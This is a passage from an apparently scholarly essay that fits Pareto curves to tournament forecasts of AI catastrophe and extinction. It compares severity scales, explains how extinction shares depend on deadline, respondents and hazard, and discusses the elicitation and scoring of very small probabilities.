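The denominator is 14.4. The superforecasters' 9.05% and 1% give a numerator of 2.20 and an index of 0.153. The experts' 20% and 6% give a numerator of 1.20 and an index of 0.0835.

The same steps applied to AI alone give indices of about 0.12 for the superforecasters and 0.10 for the experts. These are far below the indices on the share scale because the probability still drops by a factor of only 5.6 or 4, respectively, while the severity rises by a factor of 1.8 million instead of ten.

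The details of Grilo's calculation matter little. Starting from today's 8 billion people instead of 10.1 billion moves the superforecasters' index for AI from 0.120 to 0.122. He defines his ratio over a single year, although the forecasts cover the period to 2100. Converting both all-cause forecasts into annual risks would raise his 0.153 only to 0.156.

Both fits use group medians, and neither would work for some individual forecasters. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 participants put the probability of extinction by AI at exactly zero. A Pareto curve never reaches zero, so no tail index on either scale can match their answers.

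Although the survivor ratio is unfamiliar, the fitted curve is easy to write in terms of the share killed:

P(S ≥ s) = c × ((1 − s)/0.9)^α

Because α is close to zero here, the right-hand side stays close to c until nearly everyone is dead. If we ignore the last 5,000 people, the contribution to the expected share killed is c × (0.1 + 0.9/(1 + α)).

### Two curves through the same two points

The superforecasters' curves on the two scales have the same height at 10% and at extinction because both were fitted to the same values there, but they differ greatly between those points.

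| Share of humanity killed by AI by 2100 | Pareto curve on share killed | Pareto curve on survivor ratio |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 2.13% | 2.13% |
| At least 25% | 1.07% | 2.08% |
| At least 50% | 0.64% | 1.99% |
| At least 90% | 0.41% | 1.64% |
| At least 99% | 0.38% | 1.24% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| Expected share killed | 0.88% | 1.93% |

In a population of 8 billion, the two figures in the bottom row correspond to 70 million and 154 million expected deaths. For the experts, the expected share killed is 5.7% on the share scale and 11.1% on the survivor ratio. The gap between the superforecasters' two curves covers two-thirds of the range possible without assuming a curve, so a Pareto assumption narrows the answer very little unless the modeller also chooses a scale. In Jones's model with γ = 3, where the cutoff is 1.9%, the planner would comfortably adopt AI under the superforecasters'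 share curve but narrowly reject it under their survivor-ratio curve.

The gap arises because the two scales differ in how much of their length lies between moderate and near-total losses. On a Pareto curve, each doubling of severity cuts the probability by the same factor. On the share scale, going from 10% killed to 50% killed is a fivefold increase and covers 70% of the logarithmic distance to extinction, so most of the fall in probability happens there. On the survivor ratio, the same change is from 1.11 to 2, which covers only 4% of the distance, so the probability hardly changes. The remaining 96% lies between the death of half of humanity and the death of all but 5,000 people.

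The median catastrophe kills 25% of humanity on the share curve and 99.7% on the survivor-ratio curve. The average partial catastrophe, m, kills 28% on the share curve and 88% on the survivor-ratio curve. The curves differ most on disasters that leave between 5,000 and a million people alive. The survivor-ratio curve gives these a probability of 0.34%, which is nearly as high as the probability of extinction and about 12,000 times the probability the share curve gives them.

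The logarithm of the survivor ratio, ln R, gives a scale between these two. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, use it to model pandemics. In their model, a disaster of size ψ multiplies the population by exp(−ψ), so ψ equals ln R. They describe ψ as a fraction of the population, and for small disasters it is almost the same as the share killed. For large disasters ψ exceeds that share, and a disaster with ψ = 1 kills 63% of people.

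*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), a study of 565 armed conflicts, arrived at nearly the same scale in a different way. Cirillo and Taleb wanted a measure of war deaths that had no upper limit but left recorded death tolls almost unchanged. Their formula is the world population multiplied by ln R, apart from a small correction for the minimum size of a war. Recorded tolls barely change because no armed conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the people alive at the time.

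On ln R, the superforecasters' AI forecasts give an index of 0.35, a 1.1% chance that at least half of humanity dies and an expected share killed of 1.22%. The experts' index is 0.28. ln R is the right scale for comparing these indices with history. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the index for wars at 0.4 to 0.7, and Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for epidemics works out to 0.62. The forecasts therefore imply that large AI disasters are more common, relative to small ones, than large wars or plagues have been. The similarity between the share-scale indices, 0.75 and 0.60, and the historical ones is misleading because one of the two points that determine the share-scale indices is extinction, where the share killed and ln R differ most.

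### Which scale to use

Grilo rejects a Pareto curve for the share killed because the share can't exceed 1, while a Pareto variable has no upper limit. This objection holds for an untruncated curve. He still fits Pareto curves to annual conflict deaths as a fraction of world population in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, where the fractions recorded from 1400 to 2000 are too small for the limit to matter.

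The objection is weaker against the cut curve, because the probability beyond 100% has a reasonable meaning. Suppose each disaster has a capacity to kill that can exceed the world's population. A pathogen that could kill 12 billion people and one that could kill 30 billion would both kill everyone. The probability of extinction is then the combined probability of all disasters with enough capacity to kill everyone, so a point mass at 100% is legitimate.

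That picture makes the last survivors no harder to kill than the first victims, which conflicts with the tournament teams' doubts about AI reaching the remotest communities. On the superforecasters' share curve, if AI kills 99% of humanity, the chance that it goes on to kill all but 5,000 people is also 99%. On the survivor-ratio curve, that chance is 31%, which fits those doubts much better.

The survivor ratio has the opposite weakness. If AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' curve gives a 93% chance that it kills at least half. On this scale, Barro and Jin's index for consumption losses is 6.27, which implies that a loss above their 9.5% threshold has about a 2% chance of reaching one half, though they found that their simple curve understates the largest losses.

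A 93% chance may be right for AI if most AI catastrophes are takeovers by systems that have no reason to stop halfway. A forecaster thinking of engineered pandemics, or of failures in food and power supply, would find it strange. We can also test the method outside AI, on nuclear war. When fitted on the survivor ratio, the superforecasters' nuclear forecasts of 4% and 0.074% imply that 54% of nuclear catastrophes kill at least 90% of humanity. Fitted on the share scale, they imply 2%. Anyone who expects a nuclear war to usually spare much of the southern hemisphere will find 54% far too high.

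The survivor ratio also makes the expected share killed depend very little on the extinction forecast. Grilo suspects that the tournament overstated extinction risk, and his own guess for all causes by 2100 is about 0.1%, a tenth of the superforecasters' figure. With that guess, his index for superforecasters rises from 0.153 to 0.313, but the expected share killed falls only from 8.0% to 7.1%. On the share scale, the same tenfold cut lowers it from 3.1% to 1.7%. Even if extinction were a thousand times less likely than catastrophe, the survivor-ratio curve would put the expected share killed at 71% of c. A curve that hardly responds to the ratio between the two probabilities is convenient, because that ratio varies a good deal from source to source, but using it in effect assumes that nearly every catastrophe is close to total.

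Grilo's reason for preferring the survivor ratio does not carry over to most economic models. He asked whether saving a life is worth more during a catastrophe than in ordinary times, and he assumed that its value rises in proportion to the ratio. A modeller can accept that assumption about value without also assuming that probabilities follow a Pareto curve on the same scale. A model like Jones's depends on the average share killed, which is heavily affected by how many catastrophes stop at a fifth or a half of humanity, and hardly at all by whether a disaster that kills 99% leaves a few thousand people or none. The share curve's main fault is near extinction and the survivor-ratio curve's is at smaller catastrophes, so the share curve is the better default for such a model, with the survivor-ratio curve as a high case. For a modeller who believes that AI takeover accounts for nearly all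 of the risk, the survivor-ratio curve is the better default and the share curve is the alternative.

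## Why the share of catastrophes that end in extinction changes from source to source

The extinction share is the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe, for the same source, cause and deadline. It determines the slope of both curves fitted above. For the curve on the share killed, an extinction share of 1% gives a tail index of 2, 10% gives 1, and 25% gives 0.6. The tournament's forecasts for AI alone give extinction shares from 0.4% to 25%, depending on the deadline and on whose answers are used. Some of that variation comes from what forecasters believe about AI, and some from how researchers collect and combine their answers.

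### Earlier and later deadlines

The table gives the share of catastrophes that end in extinction for each of the tournament's three deadlines, along with the tail index for the share of humanity killed. The last column gives the average share of humanity killed in a catastrophe under the fitted curve, including extinctions.

| Group | Deadline | Extinction share | Tail index | Average killed in a catastrophe |
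|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2030 | 1% | 2.00 | 19% |
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 4% | 1.39 | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 18% | 0.75 | 41% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 6% | 1.24 | 28% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 22% | 0.66 | 45% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 25% | 0.60 | 48% |

It makes sense for the share to rise with time, because an AI catastrophe before 2030 would have to work largely through weapons and systems that already exist. In the written arguments that Hadshar collects, one team traced the danger from narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) to its use in war, with nuclear material or pathogens, or in critical systems such as energy and food supply. Another team feared that armed forces would bring AI into strategic planning without understanding it and so cause a nuclear war. Such disasters should end in extinction about as rarely as nuclear wars and epidemics would.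 The superforecasters' extinction shares for nuclear war and engineered pathogens by 2100 are 1.9% and 1.3%, close to their 1% for AI by 2030. Later in the century, forecasters also have to allow for systems that can invent new technologies and act on their own.

A simple mixture reproduces the pattern. Suppose extinction follows 1.5% of the AI disasters that come through existing weapons and half of those in which AI itself turns on humanity. To match the superforecasters' shares, the second kind would have to make up about one in twenty AI catastrophes by 2050 and one in three by 2100. The 50% is an invented figure, but any large value gives a similar result.

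The shares in the table are cumulative, so the figure for 2100 includes the decades before 2050, when a smaller share of catastrophes end in extinction. Subtracting the superforecasters' medians for 2050 from those for 2100 leaves a 1.40% chance of catastrophe and a 0.35% chance of extinction in the second half of the century, a share of 25%. The same subtraction gives 27% for the experts. Both shares are approximate, because the difference between two medians is not exactly the median difference. Because the share rises over time, a model with a yearly risk should not apply the superforecasters' 18% to every year. If capability rather than the date drives the share, a model that assumes very fast AI-driven growth in the 2030s should use the later, higher share from the start of that growth.

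Two comparisons within the same tournament make the size of the rise for AI less convincing. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' extinction share goes from 0.2% by 2030 to 0.5% by 2050 and 1.9% by 2100. It is hard to see why a nuclear war late in the century should be nine times as likely to kill nearly everyone, unless forecasters expected far larger arsenals. If whatever produced that ninefold rise also affected the answers about AI, beliefs about AI would need to explain only a further doubling. For disasters not caused by humans, such as asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions, the share falls from 15% to 9%. These hazards hardly change in eighty years, so a change by a factor of less than two may mean nothing.

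The figures for 2030 are the weakest. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by then is one in a million, as is the median for the fifth of them who best predicted other participants' forecasts. But that top fifth gave catastrophe only a tenth of the probability that the whole group did, so the share of catastrophes that end in extinction is 10% for them and 1% for the whole group. The top fifth's share then falls to 0.4% by 2050 and rises to 4.8% by 2100. These swings probably come from taking medians of very small probabilities from only 16 people, rather than from any theory of AI.

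The forecasts beyond 2100 cover only extinction. When the organisers asked participants after the tournament to assume AGI by 2070, the median superforecaster put extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the experts gave 6% and 7%. The superforecasters therefore placed most of the extinction risk through 2200 after 2100, a period the main questions do not cover. The planner in Jones's model cares about consumption forever, but a modeller who wants to look past 2100 has no catastrophe forecast to compare with the 3%.

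### Who answers

The superforecasters and the AI experts give similar extinction shares for catastrophes by 2100, at 18% and 25%. The experts' probability of extinction is eight times the superforecasters', but the difference in shares accounts for a factor of only 1.4. The rest comes from the experts' higher probability of catastrophe.

In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander argues that superforecasters have an unusual view of how deadly an AI catastrophe would be. He roughly estimates how likely they thought AGI and superintelligence were by 2100, and concludes that their doubts about this explain their low probability of catastrophe but not their low probability of extinction. So, he argues, they must also think it more likely that AI kills many people without killing everyone. People might fight a war against AI and win, AI might help terrorists build a bioweapon without having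 the agency to finish the job, or it might defeat humanity and let the survivors live. These are good reasons for an extinction share well below 100%. But Alexander starts from his own 33% chance of extinction by AI. The tournament's experts also expected three in four AI catastrophes to stop short of extinction, so the superforecasters' view of how catastrophes end is not unusual compared with theirs.

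The groups differ most at the earlier deadlines, where the experts' extinction share is more than five times the superforecasters'. For the years after 2050, the two shares are nearly equal. The simplest reading is that the groups disagree about when AI becomes able to kill everyone but agree fairly well about how often it would do so. The survey after the tournament fits this reading, because superforecasters raised their extinction forecasts by a larger factor than experts did when both had to assume AGI.

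Restricting each group to its best-scoring fifth changes the share of catastrophes that end in extinction more than switching groups does. By 2100, that share falls to 4.8% for superforecasters and 8% for experts. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a probability of catastrophe only 15% lower than the whole group's, but a probability of extinction 77% lower. Their expected share of people killed is 0.48%, compared with 0.88% for all superforecasters. For the five best-scoring experts it is 0.92%, compared with 5.7% for all experts.

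The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so a modeller has to choose whose extinction share to use based on arguments about AI. The choice of respondents matters less for the extinction share than for the probability of catastrophe. Across the four sets of respondents, the probability of catastrophe by 2100 runs from 1.8% to 12%, a factor of more than six, while the average share killed in a catastrophe runs from 26% to 48% on the share scale, a factor of less than two.

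### The hazard in question

The superforecasters' medians for 2100 allow the same calculation for other dangers.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 0.75 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% | 1.07 |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 1.73 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% | 1.90 |
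| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% | 2.74 |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% | 0.96 |

The share most clearly reflects forecasters' beliefs where it differs between causes, and the ranking of causes matches the physical arguments about survival. Astral Codex Ten notes that people in bunkers or on remote islands would live through the first blasts of a nuclear war and probably the winter after it. Even the worst epidemic might miss some islands and uncontacted tribes, whereas AI, unlike the other hazards on the list, could search for survivors.

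Tournament teams disagreed about whether an AGI would bother to exterminate remote peoples. One team compared them to raccoons, which an AGI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose no threat to it. Forecasters on the other side answered that an AGI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of, so the difficulty of reaching everyone by present means is weak evidence that some would survive. The share of AI catastrophes that a forecaster expects to end in extinction depends largely on which side they take.

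The tournament's funders worried that open discussion of engineered pandemics could spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers left those questions out of the main event and asked them once in the survey afterwards, without months of debate. The ratio between the pathogen figures of 1.3% and 0.2% may therefore be less solid than the ratio between AI and nuclear war. Experts may also see nuclear war as deadlier than superforecasters do. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results points out that the nuclear experts' median for extinction was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters'. If those experts agreed with the superforecasters that 1.9% of nuclear catastrophes end in extinction, they would have to put the probability of nuclear catastrophe at about 30%, well above the 20% that the median domain expert gave for catastrophes from every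 cause.

Grilo's published fits start from the all-causes pair, but using that pair for AI would misstate the share of catastrophes that end in extinction. For superforecasters, it would understate how deadly they think AI is, because nuclear war and epidemics account for most of the catastrophes in the total and seldom end in extinction. For experts, it would overstate the share, since their all-causes figure is 30% and the AI experts' figure for AI is 25%. If AI is the deadliest hazard, the share for all hazards together should be lower than the share for AI. It is probably higher here because the all-causes medians come from specialists in several fields, while the AI medians come only from AI specialists.

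The superforecasters' medians do not add up either. Their extinction probabilities for the five separate causes sum to 0.47%, and their catastrophe probabilities sum to 7.98%. Subtracting these from the all-causes row leaves 0.53% for extinction and 1.07% for catastrophe from everything not on the list. About half of these unlisted catastrophes would have to end in extinction, a far larger share than for AI. Overlaps between causes cannot explain the gap, since they would make the sum too large. Hadshar notes that the organisers asked about total risk separately, and the medians of answers to separate questions need not add up.

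### Ratios of medians and medians of ratios

Every share so far is the median probability of extinction divided by the median probability of catastrophe. The two medians usually come from different forecasters, so the result may be a share that no forecaster believes. An example with three hypothetical forecasters shows how this can happen.

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
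| Forecaster A | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Forecaster B | 4% | 0.04% | 1% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median of the column | 4% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Mean of the column | 5% | 0.21% | 17% |

The same six answers can be correctly summarized in four ways, each giving a different share of catastrophes that end in extinction and a different tail index for the share of people killed. Dividing the median extinction probability by the median catastrophe probability gives 2.5% (tail index 1.6), though nobody in the group holds a share between 1% and 50%. Dividing the mean probabilities instead gives 4.3% (1.4). The median of the individual shares is 1% (2.0), and their mean is 17% (0.76).

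The median of the individual shares best describes a typical forecaster's view of how catastrophes end. An economic model, however, needs a single severity distribution. A modeller who gives each forecaster's distribution equal weight should average the probabilities at each death toll, which makes the ratio of means the right share. That ratio gives the most influence to forecasters who think catastrophe likely, as it should, because they contribute most of the average probability of catastrophe. The ratio of medians has no such justification, and researchers use it because published reports give medians.

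The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of total catastrophic risk person by person and got 67% under rapid progress. Dividing the medians (10% by 15%) also gives 67%. This shortcut should work less well for the extinction share, because extinction forecasts usually differ from person to person by factors of thousands rather than two or three.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast on the tournament's short-run questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. That is a reason to trust a median as the answer to a question people were asked. But nobody was asked what share of catastrophes would end in extinction, so this record is not a reason to trust a share calculated by dividing one median by another.

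### The spread of answers and the zeros

Grilo worked from the tournament's individual answers, so the data needed to compute each participant's own extinction share exist. However, he published only the spread of the extinction forecasts, pooled across superforecasters and experts and expressed as annual risks. Converted back to total risks through 2100, the middle 90% of the non-zero AI forecasts run from about one in a million to 37%. The lowest non-zero forecast is one in a hundred billion and the highest is 92%.

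Someone who gives extinction a 37% chance must have an extinction share of at least 37%, because the share is the extinction forecast divided by the catastrophe forecast, which cannot exceed 100%. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance can have almost any share. The most worried participants therefore always have high shares, so any method that gives them more weight, such as the ratio of means, will produce a higher share than one that does not.

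The choice of average matters for the same reason. The mean of the non-zero AI forecasts is 0.12% a year, which is nine times the median and 22 times the geometric mean (the average taken on a logarithmic scale). A modeller who took the mean for extinction from one analysis and the median for catastrophe from another could multiply the extinction share by nine, even with the same forecasts. Grilo points out that the spread between forecasters is much larger still, with the forecast at the 95th percentile hundreds of thousands of times the forecast at the 5th.

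Seven participants answered exactly zero for extinction by AI, which no tail index can match, and six of them were superforecasters. Grilo leaves these answers out of his averages, calling them nonsensical because nobody can be infinitely sure that humans will survive. He supposes that the forecasters meant an astronomically low risk. That seems right, but leaving them out also removes some of the most optimistic people in the tournament, which skews the averages.

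The effect of zero forecasts depends on how the forecasts are combined. A forecaster who gives zero for extinction and a positive probability for catastrophe has an extinction share of zero, which a median of individual shares can include because a median depends only on the order of the answers. A forecaster who answers zero to both questions has no defined share. Zeros lower an ordinary mean slightly, but a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Replacing each zero with a tiny number, such as one in a billion, leaves the median unchanged, but the geometric mean then depends largely on an arbitrary choice of tiny number.

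The spread among forecasters is different from the uncertainty in their median. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader notes that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes is narrow, with an upper end only twice the lower. Even so, if the interval is symmetric around the median on a logarithmic scale and the catastrophe figure stays fixed, the all-causes tail index could range from 0.81 to 1.11. The experts' range would be wider, because the upper end of their interval is three times the lower.

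The AI figure changed by more than that when the set of respondents changed slightly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by AI was 0.38% among the 88 who answered in the tournament and 0.225%, about two-fifths lower, among the 78 who also filled in the later survey. Both medians are for the same question and use the same forecasts.

### Extinction and catastrophe figures from different sources

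A consistent forecaster's extinction share cannot exceed 100%, because any extinction by 2100 would include a catastrophe as the tournament defines it. For the population to fall from 8 billion to below 5,000 by then, it would have to shrink by about 60% in the average five-year period. If the same consistent forecasters answer both questions, their median for extinction cannot exceed their median for catastrophe either. If the two figures come from different sources, the calculated share can exceed 100%.

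The easiest mistake is to treat a figure for "doom" as a probability of extinction. AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Dividing that by the superforecasters' 2.13% probability of catastrophe by 2100 gives an impossible extinction share of 235%. The two figures come from different respondents, and the researchers' figure also counts disempowerment without deaths.

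Comparison tables make it easy to calculate a share by dividing one source's forecast by another's. Hadshar lists the tournament's extinction forecasts beside other estimates of AI risk, with footnotes on how their definitions and dates differ. One estimate, 5.8% by 2070, is inferred from the Future Fund, a grant-making body, and covers extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential through loss of control of AGI. Another, 0.0005% by 2120, is for existential catastrophe from unaligned AI. Dividing each by the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI catastrophe gives "shares" of 272% and 0.02%. To show how widely forecasts vary, the Forecasting Research Institute contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with experts' 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. Dividing the first by the second gives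 1,250%, which reflects Amodei's disagreement with the experts and is no evidence of how catastrophes end.

A more respectable version combines the tournament's 2022 extinction forecasts with the expert panel's 2026 catastrophe forecasts. The same institute produced both sources, forecasters in both are described as experts, and the definitions of catastrophe are nearly identical.

| Extinction forecast (experts, 2022) | Catastrophe forecast (experts, 2026) | Quotient |
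|---|---|---|
| 1.1% by 2050 | 1% by 2050, slow progress | 110% |
| 1.1% by 2050 | 5% by 2050, rapid progress | 22% |
| 3% by 2100 | 2% by 2100, slow progress | 150% |
| 3% by 2100 | 10% by 2100, rapid progress | 30% |

A modeller can see that something is wrong with the quotients above 100%, but not with the 22%. It even equals the 2022 experts' own share for 2050, but only by coincidence, because they also put catastrophe at 5%. They were not assuming rapid progress, and if they had been, their extinction forecast would presumably have been higher.

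The extinction share also changes when a modeller updates the forecast for catastrophe but not the one for extinction. Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasts of AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the year or so after the summer of 2022, and suggested that the superforecasters' 2.13% might rise in proportion, to about 5%. A modeller who adopted the 5% but kept the old 0.38% for extinction would cut the extinction share from 18% to under 8%. That would imply that faster AI progress makes AI catastrophes less deadly, whereas the tournament's pattern over time suggests the opposite.

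The error of dividing a conditional forecast by an unconditional one can also occur within a single source. Dividing the superforecasters' 1% for extinction given AGI by their 2.13% for catastrophe yields 47%, but the 2.13% also covers futures in which AGI does not arrive. The right denominator is the probability of catastrophe given AGI, which must be higher and is missing from Hadshar's tables.

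Metaculus forecasts give a 3.99% probability of a population loss above 10% and a 1.9% probability of a loss above 95%. The second figure is 48% of the first, but this is not the share of catastrophes that end in extinction, because a 95% loss leaves survivors. Estimates of that share from these two points depend heavily on the scale used. A Pareto curve fitted to the share killed falls only slightly between 95% and 100%, and puts extinction at 47% of catastrophes. A curve fitted to the survivor ratio puts it at under 3%, because most of the distance to extinction on that scale lies beyond a 95% loss. A modeller who uses the Metaculus forecasts should enter 95% as the upper threshold and treat the probability of extinction as unknown.

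## How far very small elicited probabilities can be trusted

The extinction forecast fixes one end of both fitted curves, and it is the harder of the two probabilities to elicit. The superforecasters put it at 0.38%, or about one chance in 260, and few people have practice distinguishing a chance of that size from one a hundred times smaller. Karger told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of low probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

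### One question in two formats

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the tournament's participants. It first asked them for percentages, as it had asked everyone else, and their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. It then showed the same sample a list of ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a death by lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time it asked respondents to give their forecasts as "a 1-in-X chance".

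| Median estimate, by 2100 | Asked as a percentage | Asked as "1 in X", with examples | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

In a population of 8 billion, the two AI estimates correspond to 160 million and 267 expected deaths. The respondents' estimates of catastrophe also fell sharply between formats. The ratio of the AI median to the all-causes median changed much less, from 40% in one format to 50% in the other.

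The follow-up changed both the unit and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered. Readers discussing the result under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that percentages may draw people towards the range from 1 to 99 while odds remind them of lotteries, or that a list of very rare events may pull answers down. One reader proposed separating the two effects by giving one group rare examples written as percentages and another group everyday examples written as odds, such as the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

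In one variation, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list. According to Karger, several respondents then chose the lowest number remaining. They may be badly calibrated, or they may be using the bottom of the scale to say that the risk is tiny. Either way, their answers depend on where the researcher ended the list, so they can't be used as numerical estimates.

None of this shows that the lower figure is more accurate. Karger expects examples to improve forecasts on average, and he demonstrated the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first put an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. She had good reasons for thinking stings more dangerous than lightning, but nobody has a comparable fact to use when estimating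 the chance of extinction by AI.

A modeller needs to know whether the effect extends to the tournament's own participants. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought it probably affected them less than the public, because most of the experts already had settled views on the subject and superforecasters are used to moving between percentages and odds. A critic accepted this but answered that an effect much smaller than 750,000-fold could still be large. If the change of format lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' ten thousandfold, both groups would be less affected than the public, but every published risk estimate would still be far too high.

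The superforecasters' median of one in a million for extinction by AI by 2030 does not show that the percentage format had no effect on their estimates. The public's median for the same question, also asked as a percentage, was 0.001%, or one in 100,000, yet the public's answers to the 2100 question were extremely sensitive to format.

As of September 2024, Karger said, the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* had earlier listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of the institute's five research priorities. The main project, led by Pavel Atanasov, tests which formats produce accurate answers by using questions whose answers researchers already know, such as the chance that a falling fridge kills someone. Some formats did better than others in the first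 few hundred responses, though Karger did not know whether that would hold up. He hopes to move from these questions to harder ones, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person fifty years from now. The institute's 2025 account of the tournament's resolved questions still listed methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The tournament's organisers could reward short-run forecasts in the ordinary way, with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn most by stating what they really believe. They set money aside for bonuses due in 2024 and 2030.

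Questions about dates too distant to check against outcomes used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants only for how well they predicted the superforecasters' and experts' forecasts. The published medians, including the 0.38% and the 3% used for the fitted curves, come from the participants' own forecasts, which carried no reward for accuracy.

Paying people to predict a careful group's answer should encourage them to work out the truth, because the group's answer should lie near it. This depends on the group. Karger notes that someone predicting what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject would do well to say 50%, whatever the facts. He and his colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public with a set of short-run questions. A third had no incentive, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say.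 The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group.

That is good evidence for questions on which effort improves accuracy. Effort may not improve accuracy on extinction by AI, in which case participants can do just as well by guessing what people like themselves usually answer. The 2022 medians are now public, so participants in future tournaments can start from them, which would narrow the range of answers without adding information.

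The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction, but this is weak support for replacing the 0.38% with the 0.088% of the best-scoring superforecasters. The most worried participants overestimated how worried the others were about AI in the long run, as people generally do when they judge others by themselves. This would have lowered their scores even if their own forecasts were right.

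### How the near-term forecasts turned out

For four measures of AI progress among the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
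| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' forecasts were further from all four outcomes than the experts' were. Each outcome alone favours the experts' view of AI progress by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are far from independent, because one surprise about the pace of AI could produce all four. Even one of these outcomes is much stronger evidence about the two groups' views of AI progress than survival to 2100 would be about their extinction forecasts.

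Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance, while the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

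Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast did somewhat better than the no-change rule but no better than the trend rule. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Such questions reveal little about the quality of small probabilities, because forecasts of 1% and 0.01% both look right when the event does not happen.

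The results therefore bear on the extinction point mainly through the pace of AI, since the superforecasters' figures were low largely because they expected slow progress. More evidence will come in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

Outside the tournament, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored longer-range forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. The forecasts were made in 1988 and 1997 and covered things that seldom change, over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not on every subject. So specialist knowledge can improve forecasts over 25 years, at least for a kind of event that had already happened several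 times.

### The argument that the numbers should not guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should not use these forecasts. It holds that a state that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them reasons they can examine, and that a probability without a method behind it is not such a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but their argument does apply to an economic model that recommends a budget, because that model is meant for policymakers.

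Insurers estimate risk from past cases, so their method can't be used for extinction by AI, which has none. Scientists can estimate the risk of extinction from asteroids without past cases because they have seen thousands of small impacts, can extend the relation between size and frequency to large ones, and can calculate from physics how large an impact would cause global disaster. That fitted relation is the kind of severity distribution AI modellers want, but the asteroid method can't be used for AI either, because there are no comparable small events to fit and no physical theory for calculating the threshold for disaster.

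Forecasts of human extinction from AI rest on judgement, which critics describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". The critics are largely right, since forecasters' answers differ by orders of magnitude and their written reasons resemble anyone's speculation about superintelligent machines. Forecasters would reply that they have some evidence, about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of killing people in remote places, and that it supports rough comparisons, such as AI being more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone. But it does not support a figure as precise as 0.38%.

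Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can reveal skill at very small probabilities, though a good record might otherwise earn trust for forecasts made without a method. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who always know an event's true chance. F reports that chance, and G does too but never goes below 1%. F and G forecast different events, whose true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier scoring rule.

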